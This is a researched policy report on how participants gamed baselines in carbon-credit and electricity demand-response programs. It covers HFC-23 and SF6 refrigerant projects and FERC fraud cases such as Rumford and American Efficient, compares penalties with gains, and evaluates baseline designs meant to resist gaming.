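The third project, for SF6 at Perm, is harder to interpret. Its developers drew it up in 2011 and 2012 but claimed credits back to 2008. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that the project's waste rate was 16.9 percent from 2008 to 2010, up from 2 percent before. The operator couldn't have made more gas after the fact, so either it expected the credits in advance or the records overstate how much gas it made.

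Some of the excess gas may have been reported but never produced. The two SF6 projects claimed to prevent between 93 and 199 tonnes of emissions a year, but Russia's national inventory showed no more than 53 tonnes in any year from 2000 to 2007. The HFC-23 reports sometimes listed more gas burned than produced. The sites would have received too many credits either way, but only gas that they produced counts as harm creation. HaloPolymer, which runs both sites, did not respond to Nature's request for comment.

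Auditors did not prevent any of this. One firm confirmed the original project documents, which reported that the sites were already destroying some HFC-23 before the projects began, and another confirmed revised documents that reported none. International supervisors reviewed only about 3 percent of Joint Implementation credits and left the rest to national governments. A government had to give up one of its own emission allowances for every credit it issued, but this was a weak deterrent to issuing too many because about 95 percent of the credits came from countries with a large surplus of allowances.

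### How much gas was really destroyed?

The CDM did keep a large amount of HFC-23 out of the atmosphere. Installing an incinerator cost around $13.6 million, and plants in developing countries had little reason to pay for one without credits. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, global emissions fell from 14,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009. Making extra gas and burning it can't cause such a fall, because it doesn't reduce the amount of gas released.

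CDM plants were destroying nearly 10,000 tonnes a year in 2010 and 2011. These figures also fit atmospheric measurements, according to the *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025).

Munnings and colleagues argue that the credits roughly matched the emissions prevented. Demand for refrigerant was growing, but the output limits stayed at their 2000–04 levels, so some plants burned gas without earning credits for it. The researchers compared the baselines of 12 plants with projections of what the plants would have emitted without the program. In the middle projection, the plants received credits for about 5,900 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted, and destroyed about the same amount without credit. When the researchers allowed for perverse incentives, their estimates of the net effect on emissions ranged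 from an increase of 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to a decrease of 503 million.

The middle result is based on each plant's 2002 emissions and an industry expert's suggestion that emissions would have grown by 4.6 percent a year until 2008. It makes no explicit allowance for a falling waste rate, although Haike's record shows that at least one plant could achieve a much lower rate, so the true balance was probably less favourable. The synthesis by Probst and colleagues, which estimated that 68 percent of HFC-23 credits represented real reductions, seems more reliable.

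Even the real reductions were expensive. Wara calculated in 2007 that the credits would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, while destroying the gas would cost about €100 million. Paying directly for the incinerators would have left far more money for other reductions and would not have rewarded operators for each extra tonne of gas.

### From credits to a legal duty

The CDM's board suspended the method in 2010 (CDM Watch 2011). In November 2011, it cut the maximum creditable waste rate from 3 percent to 1 percent. The new limit was below the 1.1 percent that Haike had achieved, which removed most of the reason to keep waste rates high. But each tonne of refrigerant could still earn 117 credits. At €8 each, these were worth €936, more than the €600 that a tonne of refrigerant brought in after the cost of raw materials.

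Carbon Market Watch had proposed a fixed limit of 0.2 percent on the waste rate eligible for credits. This would have reduced the value of the credits to about €190 per tonne of refrigerant, but burning the gas would still have been profitable. A plant with a waste rate of 2 percent would have had to destroy ten tonnes of gas for each tonne credited. At running costs of about 8 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, each credit would have cost the plant only about 80 cents.

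The European Union, the main market for these credits, had already voted in January 2011 to stop accepting them in its emissions trading system from April 2013. New Zealand, Australia and others followed. Credit prices collapsed, and many operators threatened to vent their gas again, despite the profits they had made.

Governments then turned to regulation. In 2016, India ordered its producers to destroy HFC-23. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable" from 2020, or from when they ratified the amendment. Operators who are required to destroy the gas gain nothing by making more of it, because they have to pay to burn it.

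The duty has not yet produced the reductions that governments report. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, estimated that measures announced by China and India should have cut global HFC-23 emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017, but atmospheric measurements showed an increase. The world emitted about 14,200 tonnes in 2023, and Montzka and colleagues could not account for 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes of that from official reports. Eastern China emitted about 5,600 tonnes, while the Chinese government reported 900 for the whole country.

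Plants may be destroying less gas than they report, or the gas may have another source that nobody has identified. The gap appeared in 2015, just as reported destruction began to rise steeply. In Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, a treaty official said that the amounts countries report as destroyed are "taken at the face value". The CDM, by contrast, required plants to submit monitoring reports before it paid them.

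## When does a false claim of avoided harm become fraud, and what has enforcement achieved?

A refrigerant plant that kept its waste rate at the creditable limit was following the CDM's rules. Richard Silkman, the consultant behind the Rumford paper mill's plan, similarly argued that no rule specified how the mill should run its generator while the grid operator was measuring its baseline. FERC, the federal energy regulator, fined him anyway, and has since brought a far larger case against a company that sold the energy savings from other people's light bulbs and refrigerators. Regulators can punish participants who lie about facts, although they often collect little of the money. It is much harder for them to act against participants whose forecasts merely favor them.

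### What FERC has to prove

Congress expanded FERC's enforcement powers in 2005, after an energy crisis in the western states. To show that someone manipulated the market, FERC must establish three things, which it listed in FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Silkman:

1. The person used a fraudulent scheme, misrepresented an important fact, left out one they had a duty to disclose, or did business in a way that worked as a fraud.
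2. They acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter.
3. The conduct was connected with a purchase, sale or transmission of electricity that FERC regulates.

FERC can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Silkman at first disputed whether FERC's powers covered demand response, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that they did.

By this test, a factory that benefits from an honest error in its baseline, or enrols because the baseline is generous, has deceived nobody. But if it ran idle machines to raise the average, it had a scheme and an intention. Even then, fraud is hard to establish because every meter reading was accurate and the operator, not the factory, calculated the baseline.

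FERC defines fraud broadly enough to cover accurate readings, because the definition includes any action taken "for the purpose of impairing, obstructing or defeating a well-functioning market". But according to the National Law Review, the court that first heard Silkman's case remarked that FERC cannot prove manipulation without proving fraud, so showing that a strategy was profitable and bad for the market isn't enough.

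### Can a participant commit fraud without breaking a rule?

The New England program's manual did not forbid a mill from turning down its own generator on the days that set its baseline. Silkman argued that advice that broke no rule could not be fraud, particularly when the grid operator had called baseline methods complex and "by no means intuitive". He also challenged FERC to say what the mill's normal purchases were, since they varied widely from day to day and hour to hour.

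Silkman also blamed the program, because its low minimum offer had kept the mill's baseline from adjusting. FERC's own staff conceded that repeating the minimum offer would not be manipulation by itself. Silkman added that power markets often pay people for what they would have done anyway. For example, a hydroelectric plant receives the market price for electricity it would have generated for less.

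FERC replied that fraud depends on all the circumstances and doesn't require a broken rule, because no regulator can list every trick in advance. The mill was supposed to operate as usual while its baseline was measured. Instead, it turned down its generator only during the program's hours on the measuring days, although buying the power cost more than generating it. FERC could find no reason for this other than to raise the baseline.

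FERC also identified false statements. Silkman's firm, Competitive Energy Services, had registered the mill as able to cut 20 megawatts. Each daily offer then presented the mill as willing to reduce its use, although Silkman knew it would carry on as normal. Silkman answered that the operator had the meter data. The operator could see the readings but did not know how the mill had produced them. Silkman also said he had explained the plan at least three times to Constellation, the company that enrolled the mill, but FERC's staff found no credible evidence of those conversations.

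On these facts, FERC has the better argument. Changing fuel prices can't explain why a mill would buy extra power during exactly the hours that counted and stop once the baseline was set. The hydroelectric comparison fails because the buyer of hydropower receives electricity, while the New England operator paid for a reduction and received none. But FERC's reasoning depends on the absence of any legitimate purpose. A shop that cools its rooms a degree more than usual during the measuring days also raises its baseline, but it can say, perhaps truthfully, that the weather was hot and the customers were more comfortable.

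Silkman's behaviour after the operator noticed the problem made his intentions easier to judge. In January 2008 the operator gave a presentation on how some participants had inflated their baselines. Silkman forwarded it to the mill's managers and pointed out that, under the proposed changes, many offers would fail and the baseline would start to adjust. Constellation telephoned him and sent a letter warning of possible sanctions for fraud, but he did not tell the mill to stop.

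Silkman said the letter had gone to all of Constellation's customers and wasn't about Rumford. As evidence of good faith, he noted that during two generator breakdowns he had advised the mill to bid in a way that earned it less than it could have. FERC gave this little weight, since someone committing fraud may forgo some profit to avoid attention.

### Twelve years after the investigation began

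In August 2013 FERC fined Silkman $1.25 million and his firm $7.5 million, and ordered the firm to give up the $166,841 it had earned from the mill's participation. They did not pay, so FERC had to sue.

In April 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2016) refused to dismiss the case. Silkman had argued, among other things, that FERC had not given him fair notice that his conduct was unlawful (Subject to Inquiry, *FERC Market Manipulation Case Still Alive After Ruling*, 2016). The court disagreed and held that he could be personally liable (Troutman Energy Report, *U.S. District Court for Massachusetts Denies Motions to Dismiss*, 2016). At that stage a judge takes the regulator's allegations as true, so the ruling means that conduct of the kind FERC alleged can be fraud even if it breaks no specific rule. The court had not yet decided whether Silkman had done it.

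The case then moved to Maine, where the two sides argued over whether FERC had missed a five-year deadline. The court held that the five years began only when FERC assessed the penalty, and in June 2019 it refused to allow an early appeal of that ruling (Troutman Energy Report, *Federal District Court Denies Interlocutory Appeal Regarding the Statute of Limitations*, 2019).

Silkman and his firm settled in November 2020. According to FERC's list of enforcement cases, Silkman agreed to pay $600,000, and the firm agreed to pay a penalty of $708,159 plus the $166,841. The total of $1.475 million was about a sixth of what FERC had ordered. Because they settled, no jury decided whether the plan was fraud.

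The grid operator fixed the program much faster. It gave its presentation on January 23, 2008, and by February 11 had raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour. At the higher price, more offers would fail, so an inflated baseline would come down without anyone having to prove the participant's intent.

### American Efficient and other people's refrigerators

In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient, of Durham, North Carolina, and five affiliates to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million in illegal profits, which is called disgorgement. FERC (2026) described the case as one of the largest and most brazen frauds in its history.

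American Efficient sold into capacity markets, where grid operators pay suppliers up to three years ahead to be able to deliver power when demand is high. PJM and MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, also paid for energy efficiency, because a lasting cut in demand reduces the generating capacity they need to buy. The company bought sales records for efficient products from manufacturers and from retailers such as Lowe's, Home Depot and Walmart. It estimated how much electricity the products would save, bundled the savings and sold them at auction. It paid retailers as little as 12 cents per refrigerator, and less for a light bulb, according to Inside Climate News' *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy*.

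Suppose a chain of shops sells 1,000 efficient refrigerators that each draw 50 watts less at peak hours than a standard model. Together they save 50 kilowatts. The sales records cost 12 cents each, or $120 in total. If capacity sells for $40 per kilowatt per year, the savings bring in $2,000 a year.

The baseline here is the electricity that standard refrigerators would have used, and it may be exactly right. But if the shoppers would have bought the same models anyway, the payment to American Efficient produced no additional saving. If a rebate from the local utility persuaded them, American Efficient sold credit for a saving that the utility produced. The Rumford mill invented a reduction by inflating its baseline, whereas American Efficient's alleged fraud is a failure of additionality and attribution. Testing every refrigerator could confirm that the 50 kilowatts are real without exposing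 this failure.

FERC found that the company had not shown that its payments led shops to promote efficient products or customers to buy them. The company generally had no relationship with the customers. Carolina Journal's *Durham Energy Firm Files Bankruptcy After $1.1B FERC Fraud Order* reports that it also claimed savings from products that shops had sold before signing agreements with it, which it called "historicals". Those claims are the hardest to defend, because a payment arranged after a sale could hardly have caused it.

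This case also depends less than Silkman's on a broad reading of fraud. PJM's rules allowed a company to sell only load reductions that it owned or had a contractual right to control. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, wrote that American Efficient had neither ownership nor a contractual right, and that the company had admitted its program was not "designed to achieve" reductions in energy use. FERC therefore found that the company had both broken the written rules and committed fraud.

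PJM also paid American Efficient about $26.9 million in bonuses for performing better than promised during a winter storm in late 2022. PJM funds these bonuses from penalties on suppliers that fall short, so the money would otherwise have gone to power stations that produced extra electricity in the emergency.

American Efficient denies wrongdoing. It argues that FERC misunderstood its contracts and measurement methods, and that PJM approved its participation more than 30 times over about a decade. A former policy director at an affiliate told investigators that the company did not believe it was causing energy efficiency. The company called her a disgruntled employee.

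PJM's approvals are American Efficient's best argument. If PJM understood the business and kept paying, it made a bad purchase, but the company did not deceive it. FERC found, however, that the company had misrepresented some facts to the grid operators and omitted others, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2026). The fraud charge depends heavily on what PJM knew when it gave the approvals. The charge of breaking PJM's rules depends on this much less, because an operator can mistakenly approve an ineligible project.

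### Collecting the money

If the company doesn't pay a penalty like this within 60 days, FERC has to sue in federal court to collect it, and the court considers the facts and the law afresh.

American Efficient had already sued FERC in January 2025. It argued that the penalty process violated its constitutional right to have a jury and an independent judge decide the fraud allegations. It also challenged the legal limits on a president's power to remove FERC's commissioners. In November 2025 a judge in North Carolina refused to halt the proceedings. According to the Troutman Energy Report, the government would have to win a new jury trial before it could enforce any penalty, and the judge held that this satisfied the Constitution.

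The law firm Jenner & Block disagrees in *Under Jarkesy, FERC's Penalty Assessment Schemes Are Unconstitutional*. In *Jarkesy*, decided in 2024, the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fraud penalties in its own tribunal without a jury. The firm argues that FERC has the same problem because the law requires it to reach its own verdict before going to court. It cites appeals court rulings about deadlines that treated FERC's assessment as a necessary step before a lawsuit. A similar ruling had saved FERC's case against Silkman. The rule that helped FERC with deadlines may therefore make its process harder to defend now. The constitutional case was still unresolved in July 2026.

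That month, American Efficient filed for bankruptcy, reporting assets of $1 million to $10 million and liabilities of about $1.4 billion. The deadline to pay the penalty had passed in June, and nobody had announced a payment. As of July 22, FERC's public records showed no lawsuit to enforce the order. Bankruptcy leaves FERC's findings in place, but it puts the company's assets under a court's supervision and makes the penalty harder to collect. FERC's order also covers the parent company, Modern Energy, and four other affiliates, so FERC may recover more from them.

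FERC had a similar experience with GreenHat Energy, which it accused of manipulating another PJM market. It ordered the firm and two of its associates to pay about $230 million in penalties, and also sought to recover $13 million in profits. In 2022 it accepted $1.375 million from them and the estate of a third associate, based on what they could afford.

### Customers who had never signed up

Some false claims are simpler and involve customers who never agreed to take part or could not. In December 2024 FERC found that Ketchup Caddy and Philip Mango had registered customers for demand response in MISO's market without their knowledge or consent, then sold the reductions those customers might make. FERC fined the company $25 million and Mango $1.5 million, and ordered Mango to return $506,502. Voltus, another aggregator, agreed to an $18 million settlement over customers it had registered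 without consent. In 2012 Joseph Polidoro paid a $50,000 penalty for registering customers with PJM who he knew could not respond when PJM called for reductions.

Investigators don't have to estimate a counterfactual in these cases. They can ask a bakery whether it signed a contract, and the answer doesn't depend on how much electricity the bakery would otherwise have used.

The main American criminal case over carbon credits also concerned checkable facts. In October 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged two former executives of C-Quest Capital, a developer of cookstove projects, with fraud, alleging that the two had used manipulated survey data to obtain more credits than the stoves had earned. A third former executive pleaded guilty. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices fraud in commodity markets, brought parallel civil cases, and the company agreed to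 a $1 million penalty. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, which had itself reported the misconduct.

Cookstove credits depend on how many households use the stoves and how much fuel each stove saves. A developer that finds 60 of 100 stoves in use and reports 90 has lied. A developer may receive just as many excess credits without lying if it reports 60 but picks the most generous fuel-saving figure the rules allow.

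### Do the penalties exceed the gains?

The table compares five of the FERC cases. Lincoln Paper and Tissue is the second mill that FERC pursued in New England, and Enerwise is the aggregator that enrolled the Camden Yards stadium. Delay is the time from the first known suspicion to the settlement or order.

| Case | What was false | How it came to light | Delay | Money gained | Money recovered |
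|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford mill | Its normal grid purchases | Grid operator noticed inflated baselines | 5 years | $2.84m | $3.04m |
| Silkman and his firm | The same mill's purchases | Same | Nearly 13 years | $166,841 | $1.475m agreed |
| Lincoln mill | Its normal grid purchases | Same | 8 years | $379,016 | $5.38m agreed, while in bankruptcy |
| Enerwise | The stadium's normal use and its backup generation | Witnesses saw the lights | Under 3 years | $20,726 | $800,726 agreed |
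| American Efficient | That it had caused or controlled the savings | Market monitors doubted its business model | About 5 years | About $410m | No payment announced by July 2026 |

In all of these cases except the stadium's, somebody who understood the market saw that the pattern of payments made little sense.

To discourage fraud, a penalty has to make up for the times when nobody notices. Suppose a scheme earns G, and a participant who gets caught must return G and pay a fine F. If the chance of being caught is q, the scheme loses money on average when

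q > G / (G + F)

For example, a participant that gains $1 million and faces a $4 million fine should be deterred if it expects to be caught more than one time in five.

The threshold, meaning the chance of being caught above which the scheme is no longer worthwhile, was less than 3 percent for Enerwise and about 11 percent for Silkman and his firm. Rumford agreed to return its gains and pay a $10 million penalty, which would have put its threshold at 22 percent. But the mill was bankrupt and paid only $3.04 million, which raised the threshold to 93 percent. A company that expected the same treatment would find the scheme worthwhile unless it was almost certain to be caught.

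A solvent company can also face a light penalty. Big River Steel, an Arkansas steelmaker, agreed in 2023 to return $15.9 million it had received for demand response in MISO's market and to pay a $6 million penalty, without admitting or denying a violation. On those terms, a company could expect to profit from false claims unless its chance of being caught exceeded 73 percent. Legal fees and lost business would lower that threshold somewhat, but use of the money for years would raise it.

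American Efficient's threshold would be 36 percent if FERC collected everything it ordered. If FERC collected only $10 million, the top of the company's reported range of assets, the people who ended up with the rest of the money would come out ahead even if detection had been certain. Increasing the fine would not help then, so it would be more useful to hold back part of each payment until someone had checked the claim.

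Nobody knows how often regulators catch these schemes, so the calculation can't show whether enforcement deters them overall. It does show that the penalties FERC announces are a poor guide to deterrence. Ketchup Caddy and Mango face penalties more than 50 times the money Mango was told to return. Penalties that large should deter almost anyone who can pay them, but a small firm with few assets has much less to lose.

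### What fraud law leaves alone

Even perfect enforcement against fraud would not eliminate most of the over-crediting in carbon markets. If the owner of a windy site predicts low electricity prices, so that a wind farm there appears to need credits, the prediction is a lie only if the owner believes something else. To prove that, a prosecutor would need evidence such as a second forecast, prepared for the bank, that shows higher prices. Fraud would also be hard to prove in the case of the Kariba forest project's excess credits, since its developers reportedly stayed within Verra's rules.

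The requirement to prove intent also leaves out harm that nobody planned. If a home battery's software inflates a baseline without the owner noticing, the owner has not acted intentionally or recklessly. The company that sold the battery might have been reckless if it saw what the software was doing and kept selling it. FERC would still have to show that the company knew or ignored an obvious risk, and the software's instructions might not mention baselines.

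## Which ways of setting a baseline are hardest to game, and what do they cost?

Fraud law does little about generous forecasts or software that quietly inflates a baseline, so programs have to limit gaming through how they set baselines. Two designs are hardest to game. The operator can assign customers to groups by lottery and compare the groups, or it can make customers buy their baseline before they sell anything back. The lottery needs many participants, and selling baselines requires the power to charge for the harm, so most programs use weaker methods.

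A method's accuracy on past data is a poor guide to whether it will resist gaming. *Baseline Load Estimation Using Intelligent Performance Quantification for Incentive-Based Demand Response Programs* points out that a model can predict well and still be unsuitable if participants can exploit it. For example, an average of recent days may fit every customer's usage until the operator starts basing payments on it.

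### Benchmarks and neutral forecasters

A fixed benchmark gives every participant the same baseline. Suppose a program pays steel mills for using less than 500 kilowatt-hours per tonne of steel. A mill can't raise that baseline by wasting power or by choosing a favorable forecasting method.

With a benchmark of 500 kilowatt-hours per tonne, a mill that already uses 450 can enrol and be paid for 50 per tonne without changing anything, as the owners of dense coastal forest could in California. A mill that uses 600 has to cut its use by a sixth before it earns anything. Lowering the benchmark to 450 ends the efficient mill's unearned payments but makes the program even less attractive to the wasteful one. The efficient mill is also paid more for each extra tonne it makes, the same problem that output limits addressed at the refrigerant plants. And if the regulator updates the benchmark from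 the industry average, a company that makes 30 percent of the steel can raise it by 3 percent by using 10 percent more power per tonne.

Another option is to have someone with no stake in the result make a separate forecast for each participant, as Verra's new forest method does. This prevents developers from picking the most favourable forecast, but they still choose which forests to enrol. The system also takes years to set up, and a developer who knows that settlers are about to arrive can't adjust the forecast to reflect that.

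Neutrality doesn't prevent inflation either. New England's grid operator calculated the Rumford paper mill's baseline, but from meter readings that the mill controlled.

### Caps, discounts and longer windows

A cap limits the damage from a bad baseline. If the operator never pays the factory in the running example for more than 40 kilowatt-hours, and the factory really cuts 40, inflating the baseline earns it nothing extra. But a factory that could have cut 60 has no reason to cut more than 40.

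A discount reduces the reward for both gaming and real cuts. With five events and a ten-day average, a payment of $1.00 per kilowatt-hour earned the factory 50 cents for each kilowatt-hour it wasted. Lowering the payment to 40 cents reduces this to 20 cents, the price of the electricity, so the factory no longer profits from waste. But it would no longer make real cuts either, because stopping the production line costs it $30 to save 40 kilowatt-hours, or 75 cents per kilowatt-hour.

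Lengthening a rolling average does little to discourage waste, because each day then counts toward the baselines for more events. The operator can avoid this by fixing the baseline before the season starts. If it averages 60 days in spring and then calls five events, a wasted kilowatt-hour earns only about 8 cents. But spring use may not predict August use well, and customers who expect to use little power in August will be the most eager to join.

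### Measuring without warning

The operator could also keep secret which days count. Suppose an inspector visits on five days chosen at random from 60. An extra unit of use has a 5-in-60 chance of falling on one of those days, and raises the five-day average by a fifth of a unit if it does. It therefore raises the expected average by 1/60 of a unit, the same as if the inspector had come every day.

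This is useful when someone has to visit to take a measurement, as with a cookstove. It adds little for electricity customers whose meters already record every hour, because the operator can average all 60 days.

Keeping the baseline days secret would also not have been enough to stop the Rumford plan. The mill expected to spend $120,000 on extra power over five known days. If it had known only that the five days would fall within a 60-day period, it would have had to buy extra power on all 60 to be sure of inflating the baseline, which would have cost about $1.4 million. It received $2.84 million, so the plan would still have been profitable.

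Calling events without notice prevents tricks like turning on a stadium's lights beforehand, but many factories can't safely stop immediately and would leave the program. Keeping the baseline days secret also makes it harder for honest customers to check their payments, at least until the operator publishes those days.

### Tests and penalties in the Midwest

A penalty for non-performance applies when a participant delivers less than it promised. It discourages participants from selling reductions they can't make, but it can't correct a false baseline. If the operator measures delivery against the baseline, raising the baseline also helps a participant avoid the penalty, as Ellman and Xiao's simulations showed.

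Some programs avoid this by having the customer promise to drop to a fixed level of use, called a firm service level. If the factory promises to use no more than 160 kilowatts when called, the meter shows whether it complied. However, a factory that is already idle that day can comply by doing nothing.

MISO has tightened its tests partly to catch this. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (2025) says that a customer with a firm service level must now normally start the test at 80 percent or more of its maximum hourly demand and finish at or below the promised level. If the factory's maximum is 250 kilowatts, it has to start at 200 or above, so an idle factory fails. It could still switch on extra equipment just before the test to reach that level. Customers with other kinds of baseline must demonstrate the full reduction they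 registered.

Companies could previously ask to skip the test by accepting a higher penalty. This favored companies with few assets, which might never pay the penalty. Under the new rules, a company seeking a waiver generally has to show that a regulator prohibits or waives the test, or that it answered a real call in the past three years and has not changed its operations since. MISO made a one-year exception for some programs that state regulators oversee.

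In October 2026 FERC approved tougher MISO penalties for market participants that fail to perform. *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources* (Howland, 2026) reports that two commissioners urged parties to watch whether the rules drive out participants that perform well. PJM asked in April for approval of its own charges and bonuses, according to a FERC letter (2026).

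To illustrate the commissioners' concern, suppose participants earn $100 a season and MISO calls on them once every four seasons on average. A company with no ability to cut anything expects to earn $400 between calls, so only a penalty above $400 will deter it. A reliable factory that fails one call in ten would pay a $400 penalty once in 40 seasons, or $10 a season on average. If being ready costs the factory $95 a season, the penalty turns its $5 profit into an average loss of $5, so it leaves.

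MISO's separate reforms of June 2026, which changed how it credits participants for their capacity, raised the same worry. One FERC commissioner who voted for them wrote in a statement that they might leave significant demand response resources "effectively benched". Another commissioner, Judy Chang, dissented, objecting that MISO would judge emergency resources on one year of performance and other resources on three. A single breakdown matters much more in a one-year record, especially if MISO called on the resource only once that year.

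### Holding some customers back by lottery

Suppose an aggregator controls the air conditioners in 10,000 homes. When power runs short, the grid operator picks 5,000 of the homes at random, and the aggregator turns down only those. Those homes use an average of 2.4 kilowatt-hours in the next hour, while the other 5,000 average 3.0. The operator pays for the difference of 0.6 kilowatt-hours in each of the 5,000 selected homes, or 3,000 kilowatt-hours in total.

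The homes left alone are called a control group, and they make a forecast unnecessary. They have the same weather as the other homes and enrolled for the same reasons. Households that joined because they are usually out in the afternoon are about equally common in both groups, so adverse selection doesn't bias the result. Households earn nothing by using extra power on ordinary days, because those days no longer enter the calculation.

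The aggregator could still cheat by overcooling the control homes during the event. A lottery also doesn't stop harm creation. If every home ran an unneeded heater each afternoon, the heaters would stay on in the control homes and shut off in the others, and the operator would pay for the difference.

The main drawback is that the control homes miss out on the 3,000 kilowatt-hours they could have saved. The operator can put fewer homes in the control group, but the estimate becomes less precise. If use varies between homes by about 1.5 kilowatt-hours (one standard deviation), comparing two groups of 5,000 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.66 kilowatt-hours for the average saving. With two groups of 100, the interval is about 0.2 to 1.0. The method also can't be used for a single steel mill, because it needs groups to compare.

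It also can't show what any one home saved. If the operator paid each household for the gap between 3.0 and its own use, a small flat that always uses 1.0 would be paid for saving 2.0. Owners of small flats would then rush to enrol. Paying the aggregator for the whole group avoids this problem.

### The fight over household meters

Even with a good baseline, someone has to measure what the homes used. PJM lets an aggregator measure only a sample of homes if they have no interval meters, which record use hour by hour, and the aggregator can switch their appliances remotely. The sample must include at least 75 randomly selected customers, divided by location and appliance size. The estimate must be within 10 percent of the true reduction with 90 percent confidence. If homes have interval meters, the aggregator must submit readings for all of them within 60 days to be paid.

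Voltus and Mission:data complained that independent aggregators can't get those readings from utilities, some of which have affiliates that compete with the aggregators. In its July *Order Granting Complaint in Part and Establishing Paper Hearing Procedures* (2026), FERC agreed that the rule was unreasonable. Voltus had signed up nearly 20,000 customers of the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison, whose online tool for suppliers handled ten accounts at a time. Another utility, AEP, charged $50 per request, which could be more than a household earned from the program in a year.

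PJM and its market monitor replied that samples are less accurate than full readings. The monitor noted that customers' performance had varied widely in the December 2022 winter storm, and that a sample could hide such variation. FERC answered that neither had shown how much sampling would endanger the grid.

Voltus also submitted a white paper showing that random meter errors of 2 percent shrink to 0.2 percent when 100 homes are added together. The calculation is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because the error in a sample comes mainly from differences between homes.

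Sampling also gives aggregators a new way to choose a favourable number. Suppose an aggregator has readings for five samples, each just precise enough to meet PJM's standard, and submits the one with the largest savings. Its figure will be about 7 percent too high on average, even though every sample was random. PJM already requires aggregators to get a sampling plan approved in advance, which makes this harder.

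FERC asked for comments on two further safeguards. PJM could pick the homes itself, or aggregators could hand over full readings just once a year, so that slow access to data would matter less. FERC left the replacement rule to a further round of written arguments. Commissioner David LaCerte dissented, warning that conditions without accurate metering were "ripe for gaming the market". Voltus's earlier settlement with FERC makes his concern plausible. But the evidence that independent companies struggle to get data is strong, and PJM could draw the samples itself at little cost.

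### Do forest projects need checking afterwards?

A forest project is usually one large area that its developer has already chosen, so a program can't randomly leave half of it out. It can instead compare the project with similar forests that have no project, as independent researchers have done, and pay according to the difference. The developer then no longer makes the forecast, and the reward for creating harm mostly disappears. A factory that made extra waste gas in order to burn it would gain nothing, because the factories used for comparison would not have made any extra.

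Swinfield and colleagues call neutral assessors and tighter rules "critical" but "insufficient". They argue that credits must be certified after the fact against a credible counterfactual to represent real reductions.

Suppose a neutral forecaster gives a project a baseline of 350 hectares of clearing a year. Without the project, the forest would lose 150 hectares a year in a quiet period or 550 in a bad one. Both are equally likely, so the forecast is right on average. The project prevents 50 hectares of clearing either way.

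| | Quiet period | Bad period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing without the project | 150 ha | 550 ha | 350 ha |
| Clearing with the project | 100 ha | 500 ha | 300 ha |
| Credited under the forecast | 250 ha | 0 ha | 125 ha |
| Actually saved | 50 ha | 50 ha | 50 ha |

The project earns two and a half times what it should, even though the forecaster is honest and nobody has chosen a favourable method. This happens because the developer collects credits in the quiet period and owes nothing in the bad one. Making developers repay the shortfall would correct the average, but they can leave the program, as the Kariba developer did. They may also start projects just when they expect a quiet period.

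Checking afterwards reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If a project saved 50 hectares and the comparison with other forests is equally likely to be 100 hectares too high or too low, the project is credited with either 150 hectares or none. The average is 75, which is 50% more than it saved. A project can also look better than it is if it pushes loggers into the forests used for comparison, or if people clear extra forest before it starts and the evaluator then matches the project with forests under greater pressure. Hidden threats like those Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues tested for can also bias the comparison.

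The claim that neutral forecasts are not enough is therefore well supported. Credits used as offsets also need to be certified afterwards, but a government that only wants to protect forests might reasonably accept some waste to avoid the delay.

Delay is the main objection to ex post payment. Suppose patrols cost $300,000 at the start of each year, and the forest they save is worth $500,000 a year in credits. An investor who requires a 20 percent annual return would value five yearly payments at about $1.5 million today, against patrol costs of $1.08 million. If the full $2.5 million arrives only after five years, it is worth about $1 million today, which is less than the patrols cost, so the project doesn't go ahead. An unlucky comparison could also leave a successful project with nothing. Losing good projects would matter, since carbon markets are one of the few ways to pay for protecting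 tropical forests, as Swinfield says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* (2026).

This is a good argument against making developers wait for all their money, but it doesn't justify issuing credits on a forecast. A buyer or government could pay for the patrols in advance and take whatever credits the later comparison supports. A program could also issue a few credits each year on a deliberately pessimistic forecast and add more later. Checking afterwards also protects developers from the large risk of earning nothing in a bad period, as happens under the fixed forecast in the example, when the forest is in the most danger and the patrols are still working.

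### Letting customers report their own baseline

Economists and engineers have proposed asking customers to report their own baselines, under rules that make honest reporting the most profitable choice. Deepan Muthirayan, Dileep Kalathil, Kameshwar Poolla and Pravin Varaiya developed one such design. In Ellman and Xiao's summary of this approach, the operator leaves some customers out of each event and penalizes them if their use differs from what they reported.

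Suppose the factory knows it would use exactly 200 kilowatt-hours, gets no value from using more, and can't predict whether it will be called. It reports a baseline, and the operator then decides at random whether to call it. For each kilowatt-hour its use falls below the report, the factory receives $1 if it was called and pays a penalty if it wasn't.

If the factory reports 220, it gains $20 when called. When it isn't called, it has to pay the penalty on 20 kilowatt-hours or waste that much electricity at 20 cents each, for $4. A penalty above 20 cents therefore has no further effect, because the factory would rather waste the power. With a chance q of being called, honesty is the best policy when

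q × $1.00 ≤ (1 − q) × $0.20

So q, the chance that the factory is called, can be at most one in six. At one in ten, exaggerating gains the factory $2 on average and costs it $3.60. At one in two, it gains $10 and costs $2. Reporting too little never helps, because its only effect is to reduce the payment when the factory is called.

The design deals with adverse selection as well as inflation. A factory that had already planned to stop its production line can't safely claim 200, because if it wasn't called, it would have to run the line or pay the penalty. Ordinary days don't affect the payment.

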